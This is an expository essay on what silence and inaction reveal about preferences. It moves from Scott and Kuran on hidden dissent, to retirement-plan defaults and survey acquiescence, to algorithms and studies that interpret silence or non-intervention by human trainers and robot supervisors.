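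Scott also distinguished a thick theory of false consciousness, in which people believe in the values that justify their subordination, from a thin one, in which they believe only that it is inevitable. He rejected the thick theory for almost every case and found the thin one more plausible. A miner who is resigned to the company owning the valley forever, but would be glad if it didn't, fits the thin theory.

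Lukes thinks covert resistance is real but unlikely ever to explain compliance fully. He cites Charles Tilly's list of reasons why subordinates comply. They may be rebelling in secret, getting something in return, unaware of their interests, or without the means to resist. Tilly's last entry is "all of the above", and Lukes agrees. Scott's evidence can also be hard to interpret. A man who works slowly may be resisting the company or may just be tired, and a man who curses the boss among friends may be saying what they expect to hear.

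### Kuran's model of sudden protest

Scott's subordinates can at least learn one another's views. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) studied what happens when people can't. He used the term preference falsification for publicly conveying a preference that differs from one's private preference, meaning the position one would take in a secret ballot. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. The following spring Ayatollah Khomeini, who went on to lead the revolution, privately told his associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran argues that Iranians who disliked the regime had hidden their dislike while the opposition looked weak, which misled other Iranians as well as the CIA.

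In his model a person gains socially by siding with others and gains integrity by siding with her own opinion. She ignores her effect on the outcome, because one voice rarely changes it. Suppose ten households in the valley are deciding whether to speak out against the company, and count silence as siding with it. Let $x$ be how strongly a household privately opposes the company, from 0 (wholly content) to 1 (wholly opposed), and let $S$ be the share of the ten that have already spoken. With invented weights of 6 for company and 5 for integrity, the two options are worth

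$$\text{speaking: } 6S+5x \qquad\qquad \text{silence: } 6(1-S)+5(1-x)$$

and a household speaks once

$$S>\frac{11-10x}{12}$$

While nobody has spoken, a wholly opposed household would get 5 for speaking and 6 for keeping quiet, so it keeps quiet. All ten could detest the company and the valley would be silent. Now give the households a range of opinions:

| Household | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
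|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private opposition ($x$) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Others who must speak first | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

In a secret ballot the company would lose by six votes to four, but in public nobody objects. Then mine waste runs through the first household's kitchen, and the owner is too angry to stay quiet. Household 2 was willing to object once one other household had, so it joins her. Household 3 needed two others, so it joins next, and so on until all ten have objected. The last four would still vote for the company, but they join because staying silent has become awkward.

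If household 3 had been slightly less opposed, at 0.8 instead of 0.9, it would have waited for three others to protest first, and the protest would have stopped at two households. The secret ballot would still have gone six to four. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) used riots to show that a small change in the distribution of preferences can greatly change the outcome.

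A crowd can be as misleading as silence, which is a problem for Lukes's advice to watch what people do when control relaxes. Kuran says many of the Shah's supporters switched to Khomeini as Khomeini's victory began to look likely. Anyone judging by the size of the crowds would have overestimated how many Iranians had privately wanted a revolution.

The model's weakness is that nobody can see the thresholds beforehand, and afterwards it is easy to imagine a set that fits. Macy and Evtushenko list applications of related models that range from demonstrations in Leipzig to audience booing and failed share offerings. This flexibility is a reason to look for evidence of private opinion from before the collapse. *Sparks and prairie fires* shows that a collapse should surprise observers if people had been hiding their views, but it can also surprise them because people changed their minds.

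### What people say in private

The obvious way to get that evidence is to ask people privately. The accounts predict different answers, particularly if the researcher also asks what the neighbours think:

| Account of the silence | "Do you object?" | "Do your neighbours object?" | If control weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered approval | No | No | Little changes |
| Shaped wants (Lukes) | No | No | Objections form slowly, as people see alternatives |
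| Hidden transcript (Scott) | Yes | Yes | Familiar complaints come out quickly |
| Preference falsification (Kuran) | Yes | Fewer than really do | Nothing, or a sudden collapse |

The second question matters because Scott's villagers share their complaints, while Kuran's citizens hide them even from each other. In a 2020 study, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found something like Kuran's pattern among young married men in Riyadh. Most of the men privately supported women working outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the others did. After learning the true figure, they were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service.

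The questioning has to actually be private. A resident who thinks the interviewer knows the company's agent will give the public transcript. One solution is to hide each person's answer to the sensitive question. The researcher gives half the residents three harmless statements, gives the other half the same three plus "the company should pay more tax", and asks each person only how many they agree with. If the averages are 1.4 and 2.0, about 60% agree with the extra statement, and nobody has revealed their own view of it. Timothy Frye and colleagues used this method in Russia in 2015, and their estimate of support for Vladimir Putin was within about ten percentage points of the figure from direct questions. Fear apparently accounted for only a small part of his public support. The result doesn't show how far state television had shaped the rest of that support.

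A researcher can't distinguish considered approval from shaped wants by questioning residents in private, because the answers in the first two rows of the table are the same. The secret ballot on the heating had the same limitation. To distinguish the two, the researcher would have to see what happens after residents have lived for a while with other employers, other landlords and other news.

The row that applies can also change over time. Kuran's 1989 model takes private preferences as given, but Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a summary of his later work, adds that private opinion eventually moves against ideas that nobody voices in public. People who have never heard anyone call an arrangement unfair may not think of the idea themselves. Miners who lost a strike might keep quiet in front of their children as well as the company's agent. A secret ballot could then show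 much anger in one generation and very little in the next, though the valley had been equally quiet in both.

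## Savers who keep the default, and survey respondents who always agree

Miners in the Clear Fork Valley had good reason to fear what would happen if they complained. An employee who leaves her pension contribution at the rate her company chose, or a survey respondent who ticks "agree" twenty times in a row, could do otherwise at almost no risk, but it would take some effort. Retirement plans are a good place to study such inaction because employers' records show what each employee did and when. Some employers have also changed the default, meaning what an employee gets if she does nothing, while leaving most of the plan alone.

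### Automatic enrolment

Many American employers offer a 401(k) plan, a retirement account that employees pay into from their salaries, with tax advantages and often a contribution from the employer. Until April 1998, employees at one large health care and insurance company had to sign up for the plan, decide how much to contribute and choose their investments. The company then began enrolling every new hire automatically, at 3% of pay, with all the money in a low-risk money market fund. Anyone could opt out, or change the contribution rate or investments.

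Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, when both groups had been at the company for 3 to 15 months. In the earlier group, 37% had joined the plan, compared with 86% in the later group. The company had also abolished a one-year wait before joining, but that seems to have made little difference.

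Most of the later group left the settings alone too. Of those in the plan, 76% contributed exactly 3%. Of everyone hired after the change, 61% had kept both the 3% rate and the money market fund, a combination that only 1% of earlier hires had chosen. The default even led some people who would have saved anyway to save less. Madrian and Shea calculated that if it had only brought in new savers, about 53% of the later group would have been contributing 3%. The actual figure was 65%, so roughly one new hire in eight would probably have picked another rate, usually a higher one, if she had had to sign up herself.

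Effort doesn't explain all of this. Some earlier hires, who still had to sign up for themselves, joined the plan only after the company had begun enrolling new hires automatically. They put their money in the default money market fund much more often than colleagues who had joined before the change. They had to choose a fund, so some of them probably took the company's default as advice, and their choice reflected a belief about what the company knew.

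### Making employees choose

An employer can also do without a default. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) describes a financial services company that did so more or less by accident. Until November 1997, it required new full-time employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the 401(k) plan. It didn't penalise employees who ignored the form. It treated a missing form as a no but didn't publicise this, and only about 5% of employees failed to return the form. The company then replaced the form with a phone line that employees could ring to join.

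Three months after starting work, 69% of those who had to fill in the form had joined, compared with 41% of those who had to ring. If the two groups wanted the same things, nearly half of the people who hadn't rung would have said yes on a form. The company changed other parts of the plan at the same time, but these changes mostly made joining more attractive, so they should have narrowed the gap.

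The deadline doesn't seem to have made people choose carelessly. On average, they picked contribution rates close to those that similar employees in the other group had reached after thirty months. The gap in enrolment shrank to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. Most of the people who would have said yes on a form apparently phoned to enrol eventually, so an observer who took their early silence for a lack of interest would have been wrong.

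### How much of the effect lasts

*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) finds the same catching up on a larger scale, using data from more than 100 American plans and a representative British survey. Automatic enrolment had clearly raised saving after twelve months, but after thirty-six months the average increase was modest.

*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) estimates from data on nine companies that automatic enrolment raises long-run retirement saving by only 0.6% of income. The effect is small partly because employees who are not automatically enrolled raise their own contributions over time. Many employees also change jobs before they have earned the full employer contribution, and departing employees withdraw 42% of the money in their accounts as cash. A cash withdrawal may reflect a preference for spending, or the person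 may have lost her job and need the money.

Some companies go further and raise each employee's contribution every year unless she opts out. In 21 such plans, Choi and colleagues found that only 43% of employees went along with the first increase and 29% with the third. In data from the fund manager Vanguard, acceptance was nearer 60%. Choi and colleagues suspect that the employees in their sample were more aware of the date of the increase. Either way, many people override a default that would raise their contributions.

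### What staying put shows

Suppose that the best alternative to the default would be worth $g$ more to an employee than the default is, and that switching would cost her $c$ in time, paperwork and thought. She switches if

$$g>c$$

If she stays, an observer can infer only that $g\le c$. This holds whether she thinks the default is ideal, so that $g$ is zero or less, or would much rather have the alternative, but not by quite enough to spend an evening on the forms. Switching is more informative because it shows that she prefers the alternative by more than the trouble of getting it. For the same reason, the landlord learned more from one tenant's letter than from another's silence.

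Both $g$ and $c$ are also her own estimates. An employee who doesn't know that her employer will match her contributions underestimates what she would gain by raising them, and her keeping the default is no evidence of what she would do if she knew.

The size of $c$ determines which preferences an observer can rule out. Earlier studies had estimated it at thousands of dollars, which would make keeping the default compatible with almost any preference. Choukhmane estimates it at about $250. His estimate is lower because an employee who doesn't contribute now can make up for it by contributing more later, so she loses less by waiting than those studies assumed.

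Procrastination weakens the inference further. Suppose that switching would take an afternoon, which an employee values at $50, and that keeping the default loses her $10 a month. Suppose also that she gives anything after today only 70% of the weight she gives to today. Switching now feels like a cost of $50. Switching next month feels like a cost of

$$0.7\times(50+10)=42$$

so she decides to do it next month. When next month comes, she faces the same comparison and puts it off again. After two years she has lost $240 to avoid spending $50, and at no point did she prefer the default. Madrian and Shea cite a model by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin in which people who don't foresee their own delays can go on like this indefinitely. All that her inaction shows is that switching today looked worse to her than switching later.

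Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% matching contribution would have. After further experiments, the researchers attributed most of the effect to the extra weight people give to the present and to the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans.

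But the reasons savers keep the default may differ from one workplace to another. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, consider opt-out costs, procrastination, inattention and anchoring, which is the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. They show that the best default for employees, and how much it benefits them, depends partly on which explanation one assumes.

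### Recovering preferences from two defaults

An observer who sees people choose under one default has little to go on, but one who sees similar people choose under two can do better. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, worked out how much better. Suppose that 80% of people take option A when A is the default and 40% take it when B is. Each person belongs to one of four types:

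| Type | Choice when A is the default | Choice when B is the default | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes A | A | A | 40% |
| Always takes B | B | B | 20% |
| Follows the default | A | B | 40% |
| Defies the default | B | A | None, by assumption |

To fill in the last column, Goldin and Reck assume that the two groups facing different defaults are alike, as they would be if defaults were assigned at random. They also assume that nobody chooses an option because it isn't the default. Under these assumptions, the 40% who take A when B is the default must be people who always take A, and the 20% who take B when A is the default must always take B. The remaining 40% take whichever option is the default.

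Inferring preferences from these choices requires two more assumptions. The default must not change which option people prefer, and anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults must prefer that option. Then two-thirds of the consistent choosers (40 out of 60) prefer A. We can't tell which option the people who follow the default prefer from their choices, so the share of the whole population that prefers A could be anywhere from 40%, if none of them do, to 80%, if all of them do.

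To narrow that range, an observer needs an assumption about the followers. The simplest is that they are as likely to prefer A as everyone else. Then two-thirds of the followers prefer A, and so do two-thirds of the population. The range widens if some people choose against the default, whichever option it is. Up to 20% of the population could be doing this, and the share who prefer A could then be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

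Goldin and Reck applied the method to the company that Madrian and Shea had studied. In their slightly different sample, 49% of employees were in the plan when they had to sign up, and 86% were in it when the company enrolled them automatically. So 63% of employees were consistent, and 78% of those preferred to be in the plan. Among all employees, the share who preferred it lay between 49% and 86%.

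If following the default had nothing to do with preference, the share of all employees who wanted to be in the plan would also be 78%, but that assumption looks wrong here. When Goldin and Reck grouped employees by pay, age, sex and race, the groups with more consistent choosers also contained more people who wanted to save. This suggests that followers were less likely than consistent choosers to want the plan, and that the true share is between 49% and 78%. If followers instead had the same preferences as consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race, the share would be 75%. A majority of employees probably wanted to be in the plan, but it could have been a small majority.

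The method can't correct a mistake that people make under both defaults. If an employee stays out of the plan under either default because she gives too little thought to her old age, the method counts her as preferring not to save, though she may well disagree on reflection. Carroll and colleagues cite a survey in which two-thirds of respondents said they were saving too little, and employees on average thought they should be saving 14% of their income.

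### Agreeing with everything

Answering a survey also takes effort, and "agree" is often the easiest answer to give. Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of what it says. Psychologists detect it by pairing statements with opposite meanings. If someone agrees both that she enjoys parties and that she dislikes them, at least one of her answers doesn't express her opinion.

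Researchers can also put opposing statements to different random halves of the sample. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser did this in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of the other group agreed that social conditions are more to blame. Since the groups were alike, some respondents would have agreed with whichever statement they heard.

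Goldin and Reck's reasoning also applies here if we treat agreement as the default. The share of respondents who blamed individuals was 60% when that meant agreeing with the statement and 43% when it meant disagreeing. If nobody disagrees just to be contrary, 43% consistently blame individuals, 40% consistently blame social conditions, and 17% agree with whichever statement they are given. When Schuman and Presser made a third group choose between the two views, about 46% blamed individuals, within the range of 43% to 60%.

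Jon Krosnick, a psychologist who studies survey methods, pooled comparisons of this kind in a 1999 review, *Survey Research*. On average, 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. He estimated the bias at about 10 percentage points. The people who disagreed with both cast doubt on the calculation about crime, which assumed that nobody is contrary. Some of them may have been sincere, though, since a person can think that individuals and social conditions are equally to blame.

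Krosnick argues that people tend to start by looking for reasons a statement might be true, and that those who are tired, bored or struggling with the question stop once they find one. Others agree out of politeness, or because they assume the researcher knows best. Acquiescence tends to be more common among people with less schooling, so it can create false differences between social groups.

### False "yes" answers in opt-in polls

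Some respondents don't consider the statement at all. Opt-in polls recruit people who sign up online, usually for small payments, and some of them click through as fast as they can. In 2022 Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked respondents in an opt-in survey whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Almost nobody has one, but 12% of adults under 30 said yes, as did 24% of respondents who identified as Hispanic.

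Answers like these distort a poll most when it asks about something rare. Suppose that 5% of respondents say yes to everything. If half of the others hold some view, the poll will report 52.5%, which is only slightly too high. If none of the others hold it, the poll will still report 5%, and all of those answers will be false. In December 2023 an opt-in poll reported that 20% of American adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same statement to its own panel, which it recruits by writing to randomly chosen addresses, and 3% of that age group agreed.

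Rewording the question wouldn't have helped much, because the people causing the error were probably not reading it properly. Pew's remedy was to recruit respondents differently. Pollsters can also include questions with only one believable answer, like the one about the submarine, and discard the responses of people who get them wrong.

### People who answer "don't know"

Other respondents give no opinion. Pollsters often leave them out and report percentages of those who answered, which assumes that the people left out would have answered like the rest. The political scientist Adam Berinsky argued in *Silent Voices* (2004) that the two groups can differ systematically, and that the direction of the difference can vary by subject.

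On race, he found that some white Americans who opposed government efforts to integrate schools said "don't know" because they didn't want to admit it, so polls overstated support for integration. On social welfare, potential supporters of government programmes more often gave no opinion. They tended to have less money and education, and so found it harder to work out which answer to an abstract policy question matched their interests. A pollster who treated every "don't know" as hidden opposition would have improved the estimate on race but worsened the one on social welfare.

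Suppose 42% of a sample support a policy, 28% oppose it and 30% say "don't know". Support is 60% among those who gave an opinion, but in the whole sample it could be from 42% to 72%, depending on what the others would say if they gave one. People who follow the default pose the same problem, and Goldin and Reck borrow from the standard statistical work on it. Pollsters are in a slightly better position than employers because they can see who gave no opinion. An employer can't see which of the employees contributing 3% want to contribute that amount.

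Berinsky narrowed the range by modelling people's chance of answering together with the answers they gave. Roughly, if people who seemed unlikely to answer but did were more opposed to integration, the model estimates that those who stayed silent were more opposed still. The result depends on assumptions about people whose opinions nobody recorded, but Berinsky tested the method in a 1999 article by applying it to polls taken before New York's 1989 mayoral election. Those polls had given David Dinkins, who became the city's first black mayor, a much bigger lead than his eventual margin. Berinsky's corrected figures came closer to the result.

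### Better questions

Pollsters can avoid much acquiescence by not asking people whether they agree with a statement. In one of Pew's experiments, 55% of respondents agreed that the best way to ensure peace is through military strength. When Pew offered a choice between that statement and one saying that diplomacy is the best way, only 33% chose military strength. Some of the difference may have come from reminding people of diplomacy, which would itself be an improvement because it gives them an alternative to compare. Pollsters can also ask directly about what they want to measure. For example, they can ask people to rate their health from very bad to very good, instead of asking whether they agree that it is good.

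Mixing statements with opposite meanings does not fully correct for respondents who always agree. If a questionnaire has ten statements in favour of military spending and ten against it, someone who agrees with all twenty gets a score in the exact middle. Her score makes her look like a moderate instead of a hawk, but she may be neither.

Pollsters have to compromise over "don't know" too. If they discourage it, some people will make up an opinion. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist, and about a third gave an opinion. If pollsters offer "don't know" as an option, they lose some real opinions, because some people choose it to avoid thinking. In 2002 Krosnick and colleagues reported nine experiments in which leaving the option out did not make the answers less reliable.

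Even a well-designed question, like the secret ballot on the heating, records only what a person prefers now. The financial services company's form showed in a month what employees would otherwise have taken two or three years to reveal, but it gave them no more information about how much they would need in retirement.

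## Trainers who give neither reward nor punishment

A dog trainer may communicate with the dog partly by staying silent, whereas employees who keep a default usually aren't trying to tell their employer anything. Many trainers give a treat for a good response and ignore a bad one, so a dog that gets nothing has a reason to try something else. If a trainer only ever scolds, silence means the dog is doing fine.

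Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied this with a virtual dog. The dog stood in the middle of a screen, and every two seconds a rat appeared at one of twelve points around the edge, three on each side. The dog then ran towards one of the four sides, and chased the rat away if it picked the right one. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and she ended the session when she thought it had learned. The dog was a program that started each session from scratch and had to learn from the trainer's reactions which side was right for each of the twelve points.

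### Four training strategies

Loftin and colleagues sorted trainers by when they reacted:

| Strategy | Usual response to a correct run | Usual response to a wrong run | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | Little |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Nothing | The run was wrong |
| Punishment-focused | Nothing | Punishment | The run was correct |
| Inactive | Nothing | Nothing | Little |

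"Usual" here means more than half the time. In two studies, 105 volunteers completed 227 sessions, of which 125 were reward-focused, 93 balanced, 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive. Some volunteers came from online dog-training communities, and in the first study people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused.

The researchers also hired people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Of their sessions with the dog, 151 were balanced, 25 were reward-focused, 1 was punishment-focused and 1 was inactive. Replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference. A somewhat larger share of trainers were reward-focused when the dog yelped after being punished, but the difference could have been due to chance.

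Only 7 of these 405 sessions used the punishment-focused strategy, the only one in which silence means approval. A program that interpreted silence as approval would have misread the reward-focused trainers, who were far more common.

### The probability of silence

In the researchers' model, the trainer first judges whether the run was correct, and she gets this wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. She then decides whether to react. If she thinks the run was correct, she says nothing with probability $\mu_+$, and if she thinks it was wrong, she says nothing with probability $\mu_-$. Allowing for her mistakes, the chances of silence are

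$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{correct})=(1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ +\varepsilon\mu_-$$

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{wrong})=\varepsilon\mu_+ +(1-\varepsilon)\mu_-$$

A reward-focused trainer might misjudge one run in twenty ($\varepsilon=0.05$) and stay silent after 10% of the runs she judges correct ($\mu_+=0.1$) and 90% of those she judges wrong ($\mu_-=0.9$). She is then silent with probability $0.95\times0.1+0.05\times0.9=0.14$ after a correct run and $0.05\times0.1+0.95\times0.9=0.86$ after a wrong one. If correct and wrong runs are equally likely, then by Bayes' rule her silence lowers the probability that a run was correct from 50% to 14%.

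If we swap the two $\mu$ values to describe a punishment-focused trainer, the same silence raises the chance to 86%. If the two values are equal, silence is just as likely after a wrong run as after a correct one, so the program learns nothing from it, however often the trainer is silent.

The dog has four sides to choose from, so the two kinds of silence are not equally informative. Suppose the program starts by assigning each side a 25% chance of being right, and the dog runs north. If the punishment-focused trainer says nothing, the probability that north is right rises to 67%. If the reward-focused trainer says nothing, it falls to 5%, but the other three sides remain equally likely.

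The trainer's strategy affects how a program should interpret silence, but not how it should interpret reward or punishment. In this model, a reward is $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ times as likely after a correct run as after a wrong one, whatever the values of $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. Here that ratio is 19. Likewise, a punishment is 19 times as likely after a wrong run as after a correct one.

The four categories are also coarser than the model. A trainer who ignores 40% of the runs she thinks are correct and 10% of those she thinks are wrong counts as balanced, because she reacts more than half the time in both cases. But with the same error rate, her silence raises the probability that a run was correct from 50% to 77%.

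### SABL and I-SABL

Loftin and colleagues built two learning algorithms on this model. The simpler one is SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning). For each of the twelve points, it starts by giving all four sides the same probability. The dog runs to the side with the highest probability, and the algorithm updates the probabilities according to the trainer's reaction or lack of one. Someone has to specify $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ in advance.

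I-SABL ("inferring" SABL) estimates the trainer's strategy during training. It can do this because rewards and punishments show the correct side for some points early on. Suppose the correct side is already clear for three points, and in earlier runs from those points the trainer rewarded 18 of 20 correct runs and ignored 9 of 10 wrong ones. She is probably reward-focused, so if she gives no feedback on a run from a fourth point, that run was probably wrong.

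The algorithm doesn't actually wait until some points are settled. It guesses the right side for every point, works out how well each possible strategy would explain the trainer's reactions if the guess were right, and uses the result to improve the guess. It repeats this until the guess stops changing. Each time, it picks the side with the highest score for each point:

$$\text{score}=\alpha\,(\text{rewards}-\text{punishments})+\beta\,(\text{silences})$$

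The counts cover the dog's runs to that side from that point. The weight $\alpha$ is positive if the trainer is right more often than wrong. The weight $\beta$ is positive if silence seems to follow correct runs and negative if it seems to follow wrong ones. If the algorithm assigned probability 1 to the strategy in the example above, $\alpha$ would be $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$ and $\beta$ would be $\ln(0.14/0.86) \approx -1.8$. Two silences would then slightly outweigh one reward.

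### What the volunteers' dogs learned

In the first volunteer study, the dog had all twelve answers right at some point in 53% of sessions with SABL. This happened in 17% and 19% of sessions with two other algorithms, which treat a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1 and choose the side with the highest average.

SABL's advantage came from how it used explicit rewards and punishments. The researchers had set it to assume a balanced trainer, with $\mu_+=\mu_-$, so silence had no effect on its estimates. Of the other two algorithms, one also ignored silence. The second counted silence as a zero, so every correct run that drew no feedback lowered the average for the correct side.

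Only the second study tested whether interpreting silence helps. It compared I-SABL with the same balanced version of SABL, and the dog got everything right in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and 23% with SABL. The two algorithms took about equally long to get half or three-quarters of the answers right, and I-SABL did better only after that. It may have needed enough explicit feedback first to infer the trainer's strategy.

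That is decent evidence, but the sample was small and favourable. Only 26 people finished a session, most had some experience of training dogs, and about three-quarters of the sessions began with a reward-focused strategy. The gain would probably have been smaller on Mechanical Turk, where most trainers were balanced and their silence was therefore less informative.

Loftin and colleagues also ran simulations to see what happens when a program assumes the wrong strategy. The learner moved around a grid and had to identify which of 192 possible behaviours a simulated trainer had in mind. The table gives the average number of steps this took:

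| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL, assuming the correct strategy | SABL, assuming a balanced trainer | SABL, assuming the opposite strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 47 | n/a |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 65 | 153 | Usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 51 | 191 | Usually failed |

When the trainer wasn't balanced, ignoring silence more than doubled the learning time. Misreading silence was much worse, because the learner took silence after a mistake as approval and kept making the mistake. With the punishment-focused trainer, I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit reactions on average and got the rest of its evidence from silence. However, the simulated trainers followed the model exactly, which real trainers don't.

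### Trainers who change what silence means

The model gives each trainer a fixed strategy. In the first volunteer study, trainers kept to one strategy in 85% of sessions, and the most common change was from reward-focused to balanced. One volunteer described ignoring mistakes at first because the dog was new to the task, then punishing them once it had learned. Another always ignored mistakes but began to reward correct runs only occasionally as the dog improved. Silence from the second trainer was evidence of a mistake early in the session but much weaker evidence later. An algorithm that estimates one strategy from the whole session will average over the change.

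MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found something similar in the rewards and punishments that trainers did give. These depended partly on how the learner was currently behaving, and not only on what the trainer wanted to teach. A trainer might praise a beginner for a move that she would ignore, or even punish, in an expert. MacGlashan and colleagues developed an algorithm that allows for this and used it to teach a physical robot several behaviours.

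An engineer can also try to influence what trainers mean by silence. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 people teach a program to play a version of Pac-Man. They varied the instructions to the teachers and tried different interpretations of silence, and both affected how useful the data were.

### Supervisors who let a robot carry on

People who supervise a robot often can't reward or punish it, but they can take over the controls. Engineers used to train robots mainly on what the supervisor did after taking over. Several newer methods also use the periods when the supervisor could have taken over but didn't.

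Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, developed one of these for driving. They assume that the supervisor regards some combinations of situation and action as good enough. She leaves the robot alone while it stays among these and takes over as soon as it leaves them. Suppose a robot car drives for twenty seconds before the supervisor grabs the wheel, and steers it back to the middle of the track. The method divides the record into three parts:

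1. It labels most of the twenty seconds, perhaps the first eighteen, as good enough.
2. It labels the last two seconds as bad, since they led to the takeover. It can label the start of the recovery as bad too, because the car was still in a bad position.
3. It treats everything the supervisor did at the wheel as driving to imitate.

The method then learns a score for each action in each situation. Good-enough actions must score above some threshold, bad ones must score below it, and the supervisor's own actions must score higher than the alternatives she had at the time. A car that learned only from the takeovers would learn to recover from a skid but not to avoid one. Spencer and colleagues report that their method learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of expert control.

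Reading silence as "good enough" is modest because it allows that the robot may be doing something the supervisor would never have chosen herself, just as an employee may stay at a default she doesn't think is best. But Spencer and colleagues assume that the supervisor takes over as soon as the driving stops being good enough. If she was looking at her phone for the first eighteen seconds, the method still labels those seconds as good enough.

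### Effort and expectations in MILE

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to take over in more detail. They start from a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. Most people would step in, because they expect the robot to hit the jar and break it. Fewer would bother if the jar were plastic. People also have to decide before they see what the robot does next, so the decision depends on what they expect it to do. The probability that someone takes over is

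$$P(\text{takes over})=\Phi\big(Q_{\text{own}}-Q_{\text{expected}}-c\big)$$

Here $Q_{\text{own}}$ is the value of what she would do herself, $Q_{\text{expected}}$ is the value she expects from the robot, and $c$ is the effort of taking over. The function $\Phi$ turns the sum of the terms in brackets into a probability. The probability is one-half when the sum is zero, approaches 1 as the sum becomes large and positive, and approaches 0 as it becomes large and negative. Apart from this randomness, she follows the same rule as the saver, who switches when the gain exceeds the cost.

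With some invented numbers, suppose that steering the arm herself would be worth 3 and taking over costs 1:

| Situation | Value she expects from the robot | Cost of taking over | Chance that she takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass jar | 0 | 1 | 98% |
| Plastic jar | 2.5 | 1 | 31% |
| Glass jar, awkward controls | 0 | 3 | 50% |
| Glass jar, but she wrongly expects the robot to stop | 2.5 | 1 | 31% |

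In the last two rows, she often stays silent while the robot heads for a jar she very much wants to keep. An observer who knew that the controls were awkward could allow for this. Her mistaken expectation is harder to allow for, because nothing she does reveals it until the jar breaks. MILE is meant to estimate people's expectations along with the behaviour they want, but it assumes that those expectations are accurate. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge this limitation and add that the model accounts only for the current moment, whereas people sometimes wait for the robot to fail in a way they can still fix.

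In a test of MILE, ten people supervised a real robot arm as it tried to fit a block through a hole. Each person first watched three of the robot's attempts, which should have made their expectations more accurate than most people's. Participants intervened about 30–40% of the time. MILE predicted when they would intervene better than either a rule that always predicts no intervention or a neural network trained on the earlier data.

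### Mistakes that supervisors let pass

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often supervisors let a robot make a mistake. Sixty people each watched a robot arm try to put 64 coloured shapes into holes of the same colour, and could push the arm towards the right hole at any time. The robot was on course to succeed in three out of four trials for half the participants, and in one out of four for the rest. The researchers falsely told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded. Everyone received the maximum payment.

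People failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's mistakes and 2.8% of the competent robot's, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust the competent robot too much and miss its mistakes. People were also more likely to interfere with the competent robot when it was about to succeed (9.8% of the time, compared with 2.0%). The researchers suggest that people held the competent robot to a high standard and gave the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. The same supervisor's silence could therefore mean different things with different robots.

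At these rates, silence was still good evidence. It was about 32 times as likely when the competent robot was about to succeed as when it was about to fail, and about 9 times as likely with the incompetent one. The likelihood ratio for the tenants was only 1.19. But the supervisors had nothing else to do, believed they would earn more by paying attention, and could see which colour went where. Few people will watch a robot this closely at home or in a warehouse.

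People may also judge a robot by its general progress, without assessing each movement. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot and tended to step in when it stalled. If supervisors mainly react to stalling, their silence is evidence that the robot was making progress, and weaker evidence that any particular movement was good. A takeover also doesn't prove that the robot's next movement would have been worse than the supervisor's. In the study, the supervisor's action was better in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the person and the task.

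### The silence before a correction

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), by Anjiabei Wang and Tesca Fitzgerald at Yale, interprets the silence before a takeover differently from Spencer and colleagues, who label most of it as good enough. One of its methods assumes that the supervisor thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse until she stepped in, so each moment before the takeover counts as slightly better than the next. Another assumes that the behaviour improved up to some point and then got worse. Either method can be combined with the more familiar inference that the supervisor preferred her corrected path to the one the robot had planned.

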